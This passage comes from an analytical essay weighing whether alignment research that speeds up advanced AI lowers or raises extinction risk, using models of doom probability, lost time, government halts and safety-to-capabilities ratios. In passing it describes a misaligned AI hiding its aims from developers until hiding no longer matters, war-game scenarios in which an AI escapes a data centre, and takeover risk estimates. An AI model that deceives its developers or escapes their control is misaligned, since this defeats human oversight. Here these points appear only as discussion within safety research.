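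Discounting reduces the value of future generations just as sharply. If the population stays constant forever, a 3 percent annual rate makes its entire future worth only 33 years of life per person. The future can still be worth much more if population or quality of life grows almost as fast as the discount rate, but that growth would have to last for a very long time.

People often prefer to have good things sooner, and they may be entitled to that preference about their own lives, but a 3 percent discount rate is much harder to defend between generations. At that rate, saving one person today is worth more than saving two million people in 500 years. Bostrom also warns against using the rate to account for the chance of dying before a benefit comes, because his model already includes that chance.

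The possibility of later catastrophes is a better reason to reduce V. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that if humanity faces a high risk of extinction century after century, surviving one danger secures only a short future. In his simplest model, according to a summary by Harris, removing all of this century's risk is worth no more than one century of human life. But the reference research needs a V of only 125 years to be worthwhile. A continuing risk of 20 percent per century after AI's arrival would still leave humanity about 450 more years on average, and V would fall below 125 years only if the risk exceeded about 55 percent per century.

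Thorstad's argument therefore weakens claims about 10²³ lives more than it weakens the case for this research. Those claims usually assume that the risk will fall to almost nothing once humanity gets through a dangerous period, and Thorstad finds the arguments for this unconvincing. A reader of the summary objected that Thorstad leaves out the main reason people expect this, that a safe superintelligence could deal with the other dangers. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* adds that advanced technology might create an immense amount of welfare quickly, before any later catastrophe.

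### Everyone dies now, or in 100 years

A commenter on *Guys I might be an e/acc* asked its author to choose between everyone dying now and everyone dying in 100 years. This choice helps show which of these views give any value to time itself.

Someone who wants to minimize total deaths should prefer human extinction today to extinction in 100 years. With a constant population of 8 billion and 60 million ordinary deaths a year, 8 billion people would die if extinction came now, and 14 billion if it came in 100 years. The later date is better if we count years of life instead. People alive now would gain about 40 years each, or 320 billion years in total, and the gain rises to 800 billion years if people born later count too.

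The author prefers the earlier date because a later apocalypse would cut short the lives of people who would otherwise never have been born. A tally of life-years leaves out this real consideration, because it counts 20 happy years before a violent death simply as a gain of 20 years. But the author later explained that this preference depended on a growing population. With a constant population, it would hardly matter whether everyone died in 100 years or in 200.

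Some people who care about the far future face the same difficulty. Binder's model gives no reason to prefer another century of human life when neither option can lead to a safe state with superintelligence. An impersonal view can avoid this by also counting the life lived during that century. The century is then worth 800 billion years of life, which seems negligible only in comparison with a vastly larger future that people still have a chance of reaching.

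At a p of 99 percent, the reference research comes close to this choice, with three months in place of the century. The direct loss of those months can make the research's net value negative only if life after a safe arrival is worth less than τ/δ, or 125 years for each person alive. In practice, the stakes must be limited to something like ordinary lifespans, either because people will not live much longer than they do now and later generations hardly count, or because distant years are heavily discounted.

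## When lost time itself raises the risk

In the models so far, losing three months deprives people only of the months themselves, so anyone who expects survival to bring a long enough future can disregard the loss. But people could use that time to make advanced AI safer, or to stop companies from building it. Losing the time then makes a catastrophe more likely, which matters however much someone values the future.

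### If only survival counts

Suppose someone cares only about whether humanity survives. Let h be the number of percentage points by which an extra year before arrival would lower p. The research lowers p directly by δ, but it also removes τ years in which p would have fallen:

**Net change in risk = −δ + hτ**

The research is worth doing if the net change in risk is negative. In the reference case, it breaks even when h is 0.2/0.25, or 0.8 points a year. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese guessed that an extra year of alignment work would lower the risk by about one point. With h at one point, the net change is −0.2 + 0.25 = +0.05 points, so the research makes a catastrophe slightly more likely. The doom probability does not appear in the formula, so the result is the same whether that probability is 10 percent or 99 percent.

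It also changes the result for people who count years of life. At a p of 10 percent, the basic model gave a gain of 20 days per person. With McAleese's h, that becomes a loss of about 16 days.

McAleese recommends alignment research because he thinks it is unlikely to backfire and so very likely to do good in a wide range of scenarios. By his figure, though, a project that lowers the risk by 0.2 points backfires if it brings AI more than about ten weeks closer.

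### How solid is one point a year?

McAleese describes two ways to estimate h. One is to measure how much the risk falls over a short period and extrapolate. The other is to estimate how long alignment will take to solve, where "solved" means a remaining risk of about 1 in 1,000. He has no measurement to extrapolate from, so the two methods agree only because both rest on the same guess, that 50 years of work would remove a risk of 50 percent.

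If alignment took 100 years instead, h would be 0.5, and the reference research would lower the risk by 0.075 points. His margin of error, a factor of ten, is narrow enough for comparing AI with dangers hundreds of times smaller, but too wide to show whether the research raises or lowers the risk. As h goes from 0.1 to 10, the effect goes from a fall of 0.175 points to a rise of 2.3.

The value of h probably isn't the same for everyone either. At a p of 99 percent, humanity has a 1 percent chance of surviving, so one more percentage point would double that chance. Someone who thinks alignment is almost impossible has little reason to expect such a gain from one extra year, just as they have little reason to expect a large δ from one project.

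hτ can be read as the chance that researchers would have found the alignment solution they needed during the lost months. Losing three months hardly matters if alignment needs another 50 years and AI arrives in four, but it could matter a great deal if researchers are likely to be close to a solution when AI arrives.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, expects time to be worth more later. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he says that three months is nowhere near enough to solve alignment, and that even a decade probably wouldn't be enough for human researchers alone. But he finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, thinking 100 times as fast as people, could do it in a few years. He expects the work to be slow partly because a misaligned AI may understand its situation and hide its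 aims until hiding no longer matters, so developers can't simply test for the failure and fix it.

Some estimates imply a much higher h than McAleese's. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, puts the risk of AI takeover at 7 percent if strong international cooperation allows ten years for safety work, and at 75 percent if almost nobody makes an effort. The difference averages 6.8 percentage points a year over the ten years. Much of it must come from the extra effort and political will, not from the time. But if time accounted for only a third of it, losing three months would still raise the risk by almost 0.6 points, nearly three times as much as the reference research lowers it.

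### Other dangers that build up in the meantime

Waiting also leaves people exposed to dangers that a safe superintelligence might remove. McAleese takes his figures for these from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe per century at about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war, about 1 in 1,000 from climate change, and 1 in 10,000 from all natural causes. The dangers that accumulate steadily add up to about 0.003 percent a year. McAleese thinks that if they were the only reason to hurry, humanity could delay superintelligence for 1,000 years without much added risk.

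New technologies are a bigger worry. Ord's estimates of the risk from engineered pandemics and other future inventions add up to about 8 percent this century, close to his 10 percent for AI. If safe superintelligence came first, it might help people manage the other risks.

An 8 percent risk spread evenly over the century is only 0.08 points a year. Bringing AI three months closer would avoid at most 0.02 points of that risk, a tenth of the reference research's direct benefit. This reduction also depends on the AI turning out to be safe, so it almost disappears at a p of 99 percent. To offset a loss of one point a year, these dangers would have to be more than 12 times as large as Ord thought. McAleese does not rule out that they are growing, and the danger from a new technology may arrive all at once. An optimist who expected cheap engineered pandemics within a few years could reasonably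 want safe AI sooner.

### If extra time brings a halt

Extra time could save humanity even without progress on alignment, because governments might use it to halt the development of dangerous AI. Let s be the chance, in each year before arrival, of an enforced halt that prevents the catastrophe. The total risk is then p times the chance that no such halt comes in time.

Suppose AI will arrive in five years and s is 2 percent. The chance that five years pass without a halt is 0.98⁵, or 90.4 percent. If research lowers p by 0.2 points but brings AI three months closer, this chance rises to about 90.9 percent. The total risk then rises from 89.5 to 89.8 percent if p was 99 percent, but falls from 9.04 to 8.90 percent if p was 10 percent.

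If arrival is close, the change is roughly:

**Net change in total risk = −δ + sτp**

Here sτ is the chance that a halt would have come during the lost time, and p is the chance that people would have needed it. When arrival is further away, a halt may come early enough to make the question irrelevant. That possibility shrinks both terms by the same proportion, so the verdict stays the same.

If s is 2 percent a year, losing three months raises the risk by 0.5 percentage points multiplied by p. When p is 99 percent, the increase is 0.495 points, because almost any halt would save humanity. When p is 10 percent, it is 0.05 points, because nine out of ten halts would stop an AI that would have turned out fine. The break-even value of p is δ/(sτ), or 40 percent.

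| What the lost time would have brought | Net change, p = 10% | Net change, p = 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.20 points | −0.20 points |
| Safer AI (h = 1 point a year) | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| A chance of a halt (s = 2% a year) | −0.15 | +0.30 |
| Both | +0.10 | +0.55 |

When lost time raises the risk, a high estimate of the probability of doom (p) can count against the research even for people who care about all future generations. If lost time doesn't affect the risk, they should want the reference research at any p. But if there is a 2 percent chance of a halt each year and p is 99 percent, the same research reduces the expected number of future lives by about 3 × 10²⁰, assuming a future of 10²³ lives.

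The research looks even worse to someone who thinks alignment is hopeless on any timescale. For them h is close to zero, but so is δ, since one more project won't solve an insoluble problem. The remaining term is sτp, so the research's only effect is to make a halt less likely.

One commenter on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a 2026 scenario in which governments delay superintelligence, comes close to this view. The commenter puts the chance of extinction or loss of control at 98 percent if the big AI companies carry on roughly as they have, and values any delay because it leaves more time for some miracle. They admit they probably can't guess what it would be.

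Another commenter suspects that humanity may be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon. They would use a long halt to make people more intelligent, then let those people decide about superintelligence. One of the scenario's authors replied that a large rise in everyone's intelligence is almost impossible within 30 years, and that smarter people might just race faster. The author puts more weight on other ways the world could prepare, such as lie detectors that anyone can inspect and a rule that developers must prove their systems safe. All of these plans need the decades that a halt would bring, so the chance of a halt matters much more to these people than the three months that a project removes.

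### How likely is a halt?

The 2 percent is an assumption, but it is within the range of at least one published estimate. In *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. *AI 2040* presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction, and 80,000 Hours reports that its authors give something like it a 5 to 20 percent chance. Spread evenly over the roughly four years to 2030, that is between 1.3 and 5.4 percent a year.

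*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a 2026 forum post, says that a pause or slowdown is relatively likely because researchers and decision-makers are becoming more worried, but that China's response is uncertain. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a treaty that would postpone superintelligence for decades if necessary. The paper concedes that nobody is about to adopt the treaty, and offers it as a goal that governments could approach in stages.

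Carlsmith (2026), a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that governments should at least make themselves able to stop AI development if the evidence of danger gets stronger. He thinks political will could change dramatically once AI starts to transform the world, and that governments have something to control because frontier AI depends on large numbers of chips from a very specific supply chain. Even so, he is fairly pessimistic about domestic regulation, and more so about international agreements.

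The relevant number is the chance that a halt would have come in the particular months the research removes. That chance depends on what causes halts, so an average yearly chance may also be wrong to use.

The AI Futures Project has run about 100 exercises in which people play governments, AI companies and the AIs themselves. Kokotajlo says that the players in charge of countries often lose control of the situation, then suddenly reverse course after an incident such as an AI escaping from a data centre and cooperate to shut everything down, usually too late. Role-play is weak evidence about real governments, and most of these games begin only months before AI automates AI research. Still, a frightening incident would plausibly do more for a treaty than another year without one.

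If incidents cause halts, a speed-up might do less harm than the formula implies. Research that brings every later milestone forward by three months also brings the incidents forward, so governments have just as long to react before AI arrives. If half of the 2 percent depends on such incidents, only the other half is lost, and the break-even p rises from 40 to 80 percent.

Governments would still lose three months of preparation, though. They need calendar time to negotiate and to build the devices that would let each country check what the other's data centres are doing. And some research would shorten the period after the incident, when a halt would be most likely. An example is a method for automating alignment research that also sped up capabilities research.

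### Halts that leak, end or never end

The formula assumes that a halt prevents the catastrophe. If a risk r remains after a halt, losing τ adds only sτ(p − r) to the total risk. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if the plan in *AI 2040* goes ahead. With r at 15 percent and s at 2 percent, the reference research breaks even at a p of 55 percent instead of 40. For someone who puts p at 99 percent, the research still raises the total risk by about 0.2 percentage points.

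A halt might fail partly because governments can count chips more easily than they can police ideas. Carlsmith points out that as algorithms improve, any computing power outside the controls becomes more dangerous, which could limit how long a halt lasts. Kokotajlo is less worried about secret projects, since about 99 percent of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare and inspect. He expects a project using smuggled chips to fall behind the open ones. His argument depends on the open projects continuing to advance, so it applies to a managed slowdown but not to a complete shutdown.

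The commenter who hopes for a miracle would go further and restrict what AI researchers can publish. A possible problem, raised in a reply, is that if American and Chinese officials watched each other's laboratories and someone discovered a very efficient algorithm for superintelligence, both governments would know the algorithm and either could run it in secret.

A halt that ends badly could be worse than no halt at all. Kokotajlo expects that if a deal collapsed after years of chip production, companies would resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power, and AI would improve faster than before. *AI 2040* therefore includes ways to destroy any data centre built after the deal. McAleese adds that cheaper hardware would let more organisations build superintelligence, including some that couldn't afford a safety team. If r were higher than p for these reasons, a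 speed-up that made the halt less likely would reduce the total risk.

Carlsmith also worries that international restraint could concentrate power or give authoritarian governments an advantage. These outcomes may not count as doom as p defines it, but someone who cares about more than survival would want to subtract their harm from the value of a halt.

Other people fear that a halt would become permanent. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that recent progress has depended on a surge of investment, that a pause would scare investors away, and that restarting would be hard. wolajacy also says that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk. In the formula, this adds the chance of a permanent halt to r. Someone who thought that one halt in five would become permanent, and that a permanent halt would be as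 bad as extinction, should prefer to avoid a halt if p is 10 percent, but would still be much better off with one if p is 99 percent.

Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a permanent halt is very unlikely, because people won't forget about something so valuable. She compares people who worry about one to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. Kokotajlo's main objection to a complete shutdown is also that it probably wouldn't last. The worry that a halt would be permanent is in tension with the worry that it would end in a sudden race, because the more likely investors are to abandon AI for good, the less reason there is to fear such a race.

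A halt could also preserve most of the benefits. Kokotajlo thinks that even AI frozen at its mid-2026 level would, over 20 years, change the world about as much as the internet did. He proposes pausing later, once AI outperforms top human experts. He thinks people could probably control such AI, and it could double the economy every year. That would provide much of what attracts Bostrom to an early arrival, though perhaps not the cure for ageing.

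### Whether to plan for a halt or for its absence

In the autumn of 2026, the writer Scott Alexander started an argument about how much people should bet on a halt to building superintelligence. He criticized a strategy he named SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Its supporters want companies and countries to stop building superintelligence whatever their rivals do, and worried employees, including those in alignment roles, to quit.

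In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Alexander thinks a global pause would be best but probably won't happen. Alexander therefore thinks that in many of the futures where humanity survives, there is no pause, and the companies that take alignment seriously build safe AI first. He calls this fallback Plan C, and argues that those companies would give it up if they stopped and their best people left.

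In the model's terms, Alexander thinks s is low and δ is worth having. He says SURA makes sense only to people who accept some combination of four claims: that alignment is probably doomed, at least in a race; that racing uses up valuable time; that quitting helps bring about a pause; and that building something so dangerous is simply wrong. The first claim implies a small δ, and the second implies a large h or s. If quitting does help bring about a pause, it raises s. The moral claim has no place in an expected-value model, and someone who accepts it might refuse to join even a project with positive net value.

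Mowshowitz agrees that the likely absence of a pause is Alexander's strongest point, but doubts that people have to choose. He expects reasonable versions of SURA to help with the fallback too, though he isn't sure. *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* (Herd and cousin_it, 2026) treats the two efforts as competing for the same money. Herd and cousin_it agreed on much more by the end than when they began. Alignment research that brings advanced AI closer makes the two efforts conflict in another way, because it leaves activists less time to win.

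In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues against the fallback. As he describes it, the more careful companies race to get as far ahead as they can, pause just before AI becomes truly dangerous, and use their lead to work on safety. He thinks this amounts to the cruder argument that the good guys must get there first. He would rather people act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same.

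The survival model can quantify his complaint. Suppose racing brings AI a year closer, with h at one percentage point and s at 2 percent. Losing that year raises the risk by almost three points if p is 99 percent, and by 1.2 points if p is 10 percent. The lead would have to reduce the risk by at least that much to make up for it. Greenblatt supposes that a leading company might have a lead of two to nine months. Those months could be very productive, because researchers would have powerful AI to study and to help with the research. But if every company follows the same plan, each may gain little or no lead, and everyone would still lose the year.

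In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander says his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He accepts that the companies may fail to agree on one.

It may be possible to keep the alignment research without the speed-up. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a leading company stop its capabilities research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if no rival follows. If rivals also pause, the alignment work continues while advanced AI arrives later, so δ comes with a negative τ. If they don't, the company has lost some of its lead. Irving thinks this version of a unilateral pause avoids Alexander's objections. But it requires the company to judge from ambiguous evidence whether rivals are following, and he says companies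 tend not to act on such evidence.

As the argument about quitting implies, alignment research may also change s directly, which both formulas leave out. If well-behaved chatbots make governments less worried, a halt becomes less likely in every remaining year. With five years to go, a fall in s from 2 to 1.9 percent does as much damage as losing three months. Research that catches a model deceiving its developers could raise s by the same amount, which would make up for shortening the remaining time by three months.

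## Comparing a project's safety gain with its speed-up

Few researchers estimate a horizon or the chance of a halt before they choose a project. Many just ask whether it would advance safety more than capabilities, and go ahead if so. This test is based on the principle of differential technological development. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) describes the principle as holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up those that make people safer, and traces the term to a 2002 paper by Bostrom.

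To say that a project advances safety more than it speeds up advanced AI, a researcher needs to measure both effects in a common unit. The usual approach is to imagine a race between safety progress and progress toward advanced AI.

### The race behind the test

Suppose making AI safe takes a fixed amount of further work, F, and building it takes a fixed amount, G. Each year the world does f units of safety work and g units of capabilities work. The safety work will then be finished in F/f years and the capabilities work in G/g years, and the result is doom if the capabilities work is finished first.

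Now a project adds a units of safety work and c units of capabilities work. Safety is ready a/f years sooner, and AI arrives c/g years sooner, so c/g is the time removed, τ. The project improves humanity's position if a/f is greater than c/g, which is the same as:

**a/c > f/g**

In other words, the project helps if its ratio of safety work to capabilities work is higher than the rest of the world's.

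Ryan Carey described roughly this model in a 2022 forum note. If the world devotes only 3 percent of its AI work to safety, f/g is 3/97, and a project that is half safety and half capabilities passes easily, as does one that is 90 percent capabilities. Carey concluded that the typical safety researcher should worry a bit less about helping capabilities and a bit more about how much they contribute to safety. He made an exception for work that might help capabilities enormously, such as schemes for AI that improves itself.

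The 3 percent was only an illustration. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites a figure from Anthropic that is not much higher. About 6 percent of the company's research computing power went to safety in one week of 2026. If the same share held worldwide, a project would pass with one unit of safety work for every 15 units of capabilities work.

Today's ratio may be too lenient a standard, though. One project can decide the outcome only if the race is close, which may happen mainly in worlds where many people have turned to safety, according to a reply to Carey's note. If safety's share averages 30 percent between now and the arrival of advanced AI, the cut-off ratio is 3/7, and the project that is 90 percent capabilities fails.

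### A stricter cut-off

Gooen and Shovelain's 2015 race model, in *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects*, uses a different cut-off. It compares a project's ratio of safety work to capabilities work with F/G, the same ratio for the work that remains. If safety needs 2,000 more units and capabilities need 20, a project has to supply at least 100 units of safety work for each unit of capabilities work. A project that supplies 20 makes things worse by this standard, although its ratio is more than 600 times Carey's cut-off.

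Both cut-offs can be right, because they suit different kinds of uncertainty. The project that supplies 20 units of safety work and one of capabilities work leaves 1,980 units of safety and 19 of capabilities. Everyone else must now produce 104 units of safety work for each unit of capabilities work, instead of 100. If we know F and G but not how the world will divide its effort, the project makes success less likely. If we know the world's effort but not F and G, the project makes success more likely, because it saves more time on safety work than it takes away by advancing capabilities.

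The cut-offs agree when the race is close, because F/G then equals f/g. They differ most when safety is far behind, as people with high doom estimates think it is.

Gooen and Shovelain also ask how much a group of safety organisations would have to do to get safety work finished before AI arrives, rather than just to help. Suppose 2,000 units of safety work and 200 of capabilities work remain, and the outside world does 20 units of capabilities work a year. AI would arrive in ten years, so total safety work would have to reach 200 units a year. If the group leaks capabilities research, each unit leaked per year raises that requirement by ten. Gooen and Shovelain therefore suggest that safety organisations could share risky results with one another without publishing them.

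Gooen objected to Carey's version, writing that someone who does a little harm isn't doing good just because the average researcher does a lot. The objection fails within the race model, because average research brings safety and AI forward by the same number of years and so doesn't change which arrives first. But it holds if lost time matters for some other reason. For example, if governments might halt AI development, a project with an average ratio leaves them less time to do it without making safety any more likely to arrive first.

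### Measuring the two sides

Researchers usually know roughly what a project is for, but not the ratio of its safety gain to its speed-up. The forum writer jimrandomh argued in 2023 that most practical alignment techniques both improve the odds of success and bring AI closer, so it makes little sense to sort them into safety and capabilities. For example, jimrandomh complained that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) helps a lot with the kind of alignment that companies need to sell a product, but much less with the kind that would stop a superintelligence from killing everyone.

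The same writer expects that people who join AI companies to work on alignment will look for a project with a good ratio, fail to find one, and settle for something just good enough to defend to their friends. People who have many ideas and don't mind dropping most of them should do better. If this is right, a project whose ratio is only just good enough by its own team's estimate probably falls short.

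Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, propose measuring a project's effects on both safety and general capabilities. For instance, a researcher who has a new way of making a model notice unusual inputs should report how much better the model notices them, and whether it has also become more accurate at recognising ordinary images. Hendrycks and Mazeika call any gain in general ability a capabilities externality. They want safety researchers to improve the balance between safety and capabilities, and preferably to avoid capabilities externalities altogether. Avoiding them altogether is a much stricter standard than beating the world's ratio.

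Their advice can change what a project works on. For example, making a model more truthful could mean making it more accurate, more honest, or better calibrated. A well-calibrated model is right about 80 percent of the time when it is 80 percent confident. Greater accuracy is clearly a gain in capabilities, so they recommend working on honesty and calibration.

*Safetywashing*, a later paper by Ren, Basart, Hendrycks, Mazeika and others (2024), suggests that safety gains are hard to measure too. The researchers gave 26 chat models a general capabilities score based on 12 standard tests, then checked whether the models that ranked high on it also ranked high on safety tests. For MT-Bench, which uses language models to judge how well a chatbot's answers match human preferences, the correlation with the capabilities score was 79 percent. The capabilities tests correlated with one another at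 about 68 percent on average. A high MT-Bench score was therefore at least as good a sign of a capable model as a high score on a typical capabilities test.

These correlations compare whole models, so they don't show what any particular method does. A method could raise a model's MT-Bench score without making it more capable. But a team can't treat a higher score as safety progress without checking, and Ren and colleagues found it hard to predict which safety tests would turn out to be independent of capabilities. Even a perfect safety test would measure progress in points, whereas the race model requires an estimate of how much of the remaining work the project has done.

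### Passing the test when doom is likely

A project can pass the test and still have a negative net value. Suppose we expect safety to be ready in 20 years at the present pace and AI to arrive in ten, and the gap between the two dates is normally distributed with a standard deviation of five years. Safety is ready first only if the gap is at least two standard deviations smaller than expected, so p, the probability that AI arrives first, is about 97.7 percent.

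A project that saves one year of safety work and brings AI half a year closer has a ratio of 2. This is well above the rest of the world's ratio of 1, since each year the world does one year's worth of both safety and AI work. But the project only breaks even by Gooen and Shovelain's standard, because the ratio of remaining safety work to remaining AI work is 20 to 10, which is also 2.

The project narrows the expected gap from ten years to 9.5, which lowers p by about 0.6 points. With a horizon of 40 years, that adds 0.24 years of life per person. But in the basic model, bringing AI half a year closer takes away 0.49 years, because hardly anyone can expect to get the time back. Each person loses about three months overall.

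If AI were instead 26.4 years away, p would be 10 percent. The same project would lower p by about 1.6 percentage points, a gain of 0.66 years per person, and the lost time would subtract only 0.04 years.

The test ignores the value of the time before arrival, which matters more as p rises. Let h be the fall in p from an extra year before arrival, as before. In the race model, saving a year of safety work has the same effect, because it also narrows the gap by a year. For a small project, the basic model then gives:

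**Break-even ratio = 1 + p/(hL)**

The ratio is the number of years of safety work a project saves for each year sooner that advanced AI arrives. The 1 is the test's cut-off, and p/(hL) is the extra safety work needed to make up for the lost months of life. The table assumes that safety will be ready in 20 years and that L is 40.

| AI arrives in | p | Fall in p per year (h) | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
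| 26.4 years | 10% | 3.5 points | 1.07 |
| 20 years | 50% | 8.0 points | 1.16 |
| 10 years | 97.7% | 1.1 points | 3.3 |
| 8.4 years | 99% | 0.5 points | 5.6 |

So the simple test is nearly right for someone whose doom estimate is 10 percent, and still close at 50 percent. At 99 percent, a project must save more than five years of safety work for each year it brings advanced AI closer. The requirement climbs steeply because a bigger gap raises p, so people are more likely to lose the time for good, and lowers h, so narrowing the gap by a year is less likely to change the outcome. Someone who counts all future generations would use a far larger L, which brings the break-even ratio back to almost exactly 1.

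### Work that takes years in a row

Soares made a different objection in 2022, after repeatedly meeting researchers who said their work advanced capabilities but advanced alignment more. He thought most such work did more harm than good. In their argument, all safety work is interchangeable, whereas he distinguishes work that many people can do at the same time from work that has to be done in sequence.

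He gives a simplified example in which aligning AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can split 900 of these into separate five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four tasks that take 25 years each, however many people work on them. Different people can do these four tasks at the same time, but the whole effort still takes at least 25 years.

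If AI is 26 years away, there is one year to spare. A project that brings it two years closer leaves only 24, so nobody can finish the four long tasks in time. This is fatal even if the project completes the other 900 person-years of work. The project would still look superb by the ratio test, since it does 90 percent of the remaining safety work and removes only about 8 percent of the remaining time.

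Soares thinks the long tasks are mostly theoretical. He doubts that anyone could have produced general relativity without working alone for years, and says that fields often need a new generation of researchers to replace concepts that were subtly wrong. By contrast, a large group can study the behaviour of existing AI systems in parallel. He also says that skilled alignment researchers rarely add to one another's progress, because each new researcher tends to pursue a new direction. He had tried several times, without success, to get people capable of leading research to work on the same direction.

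One reader replied that this is normal, since chip design, web development and building unaligned AI don't go four times as fast with four times the people either.

A project brings AI closer only if it speeds up whatever is holding AI back. If capabilities research, like alignment research, depends on a few long tasks, a project that helps only with the parallel work in both fields brings AI only slightly closer. A commenter who raised this possibility guessed that Soares would reject it because he thinks developers can reach advanced AI by improving current methods, with few or no new insights that take decades.

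Soares calls alignment research humanity's biggest hope, and his conclusion is not a case against the field as a whole. He is much more favorable to theoretical work on how minds pursue goals, even where it might help capabilities, partly because it makes progress on the long tasks. He also thinks the people doing it are less likely to publish a dangerous advance. But he warns that if unusual research of this kind does bring AI closer, it may bring it much closer.

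### How much the lost years matter

In Soares's example, losing two years is decisive because AI is exactly 26 years away. If AI were 40 years away, the loss would do no damage, and if it were 20 years away, the long tasks would not be finished anyway. One commenter asked him how large the effects were, since almost everything people do has some effect on when AI arrives and other effects are often larger.

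A version of his example with an uncertain arrival date shows what those magnitudes depend on. Suppose AI is equally likely to arrive any time between 15 and 35 years from now. The chance that people get the 25 years they need is 50 percent, and a project that brings AI two years closer reduces it to 40 percent. But the project also guarantees that the 900 person-years of parallel work get done. If others had only a 60 percent chance of doing that work in time, humanity's chance of success would be 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 percent, without the project and 40 percent with it. The project would lower the chance of success only if others were more than 80 percent likely to finish the parallel work without it.

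Soares thinks the long tasks, not the parallel work, hold alignment back. Someone who expects companies to neglect even the easier, parallel work could accept his distinction and still support the project.

The commenter who asked for magnitudes thought the important period runs from when people understand the basic shape of advanced AI to when it becomes strongly superintelligent. They guessed that each doubling of this period is worth between 0.5 and 1 percent of the value of the future. If that means percentage points of survival, lengthening the period by 15 to 32 percent would be worth as much as the 0.2 points in the reference case. The commenter suggested that keeping the systems people build close to the limit of what is possible could lengthen the period, because there would be fewer sudden jumps.

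One person who disagreed expected people to build superintelligence before they understood what it was made of, which would leave no such period to lengthen. Another asked why research by safety-minded people would not bring the period's end forward as much as its beginning.

### Whether rough methods could be enough

The long tasks matter most if alignment needs a complete theory. One reader of Soares's argument found it persuasive on that assumption, but suggested that people might need only methods that work on AI systems of roughly human ability, even if nobody fully understands them. Developers could use those systems to improve the methods before building anything stronger, and repeat the process at each step. This approach, which the reader called "alignment escape velocity", requires safety methods to stay ahead of capabilities throughout. The reader expected AI to take years to go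 from ordinary human ability to far beyond it.

Another commenter questioned whether anyone can tell in advance which work is serial. Most of Soares's examples come from mathematics and theoretical physics, which depend unusually heavily on long individual effort, while engineering can speed up a great deal when more people join, as in wartime. The reply from Soares's side was that alignment isn't an engineering problem yet. Thousands of engineers could help once somebody has worked out how to do it even in principle, but nobody has yet.

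There is still practical disagreement about research such as interpretability. Working out how to interpret a new type of neural network may take several discoveries in sequence, while a known method can be applied to thousands of networks in parallel. Projects within the same field could therefore have quite different net values.

Gan's model of an AI company limits how far money can replace time, even though it has no long theoretical tasks. Suppose a government caps the danger that the company may create each month. Without any safety knowledge, the company's AI model would exceed the cap 57 times over by the end of development. Even if the company used all its computing power for safety research, it would need at least 17 months to learn enough to comply, because extra computing power speeds up learning only to a limited extent in Gan's model.

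For the same reason, the source of extra computing power for safety matters. In Gan's main scenario, a small increase removes 25 percent more danger if the company takes it from capabilities research than from customers. The amount of safety research is the same in both cases, but slower capabilities research also gives safety knowledge more time to build up before stronger models arrive.

### Whether better models make up for lost time

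Some researchers accept that they are bringing AI closer but say that safety work will go faster once there are stronger models to study. Soares imagines one of them adding that alignment will have attracted many talented people and a lot of money by then. He doubts this, and argues that the newcomers would still lack time for tasks that take many years, because he expects competitors to make the same discoveries and excited developers to press ahead.

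Hendrycks and Mazeika add that safety researchers don't need to advance capabilities themselves to get stronger models to study. They can study plenty of important safety problems on existing models and use stronger ones when they appear, since other people are already working hard on those.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes the related argument that when developers race, researchers have less time with AI systems at each level of capability before stronger ones replace them, so they make less safety progress at every level. This applies to a project that speeds up all later development, but not to one that brings every future model forward by three months, because the intervals between models stay the same and researchers have just as long with each one.

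Stronger models could also change which work is serial. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that progress depends on both the amount of research effort available and "parallelization technology", the means of dividing up work, coordinating it and combining the results. Anthropic's teams of AI agents are one example. If such teams can divide up the theoretical tasks Soares has in mind, the 25-year minimum falls. But companies could use the same technology to divide up capabilities research, so it would not necessarily help safety research finish first.

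AI could shorten even a task that can't be divided among researchers, by thinking faster. Kokotajlo imagines AI researchers that think 100 times as fast as a person. One of them could do 25 years of uninterrupted thinking in three months, though experiments might still take longer. The most valuable three months would then be those between the creation of trustworthy AI researchers and the arrival of AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. A project that brings both dates forward by three months removes three months of human research, which is a small part of a 25-year task. If it brings only the dangerous AI forward, it could remove three months of the AI researchers' work, which is equivalent to the whole task.

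## How sensitive the verdict is to the inputs

The verdict on the reference case has already changed several times with assumptions about how likely doom is, how long people live afterwards and what they would have done with the lost time. Varying one input at a time, with the others kept at their reference values, shows which inputs can reverse the verdict alone.

The doom estimate, p, does not have the largest effect. At a p of 5 percent the research gains 25 days per person, and at 99.5 percent it loses 61. The difference can't be much more than three months, because p only affects how likely people are to get the three lost months back. The doom estimate matters so much in practice because the research breaks even at 32 percent, in the middle of the estimates people actually hold.

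### One input at a time

The table gives each of the other inputs a low and a high value:

- The risk reduction, δ, runs from a tenth of its reference value to ten times that value.
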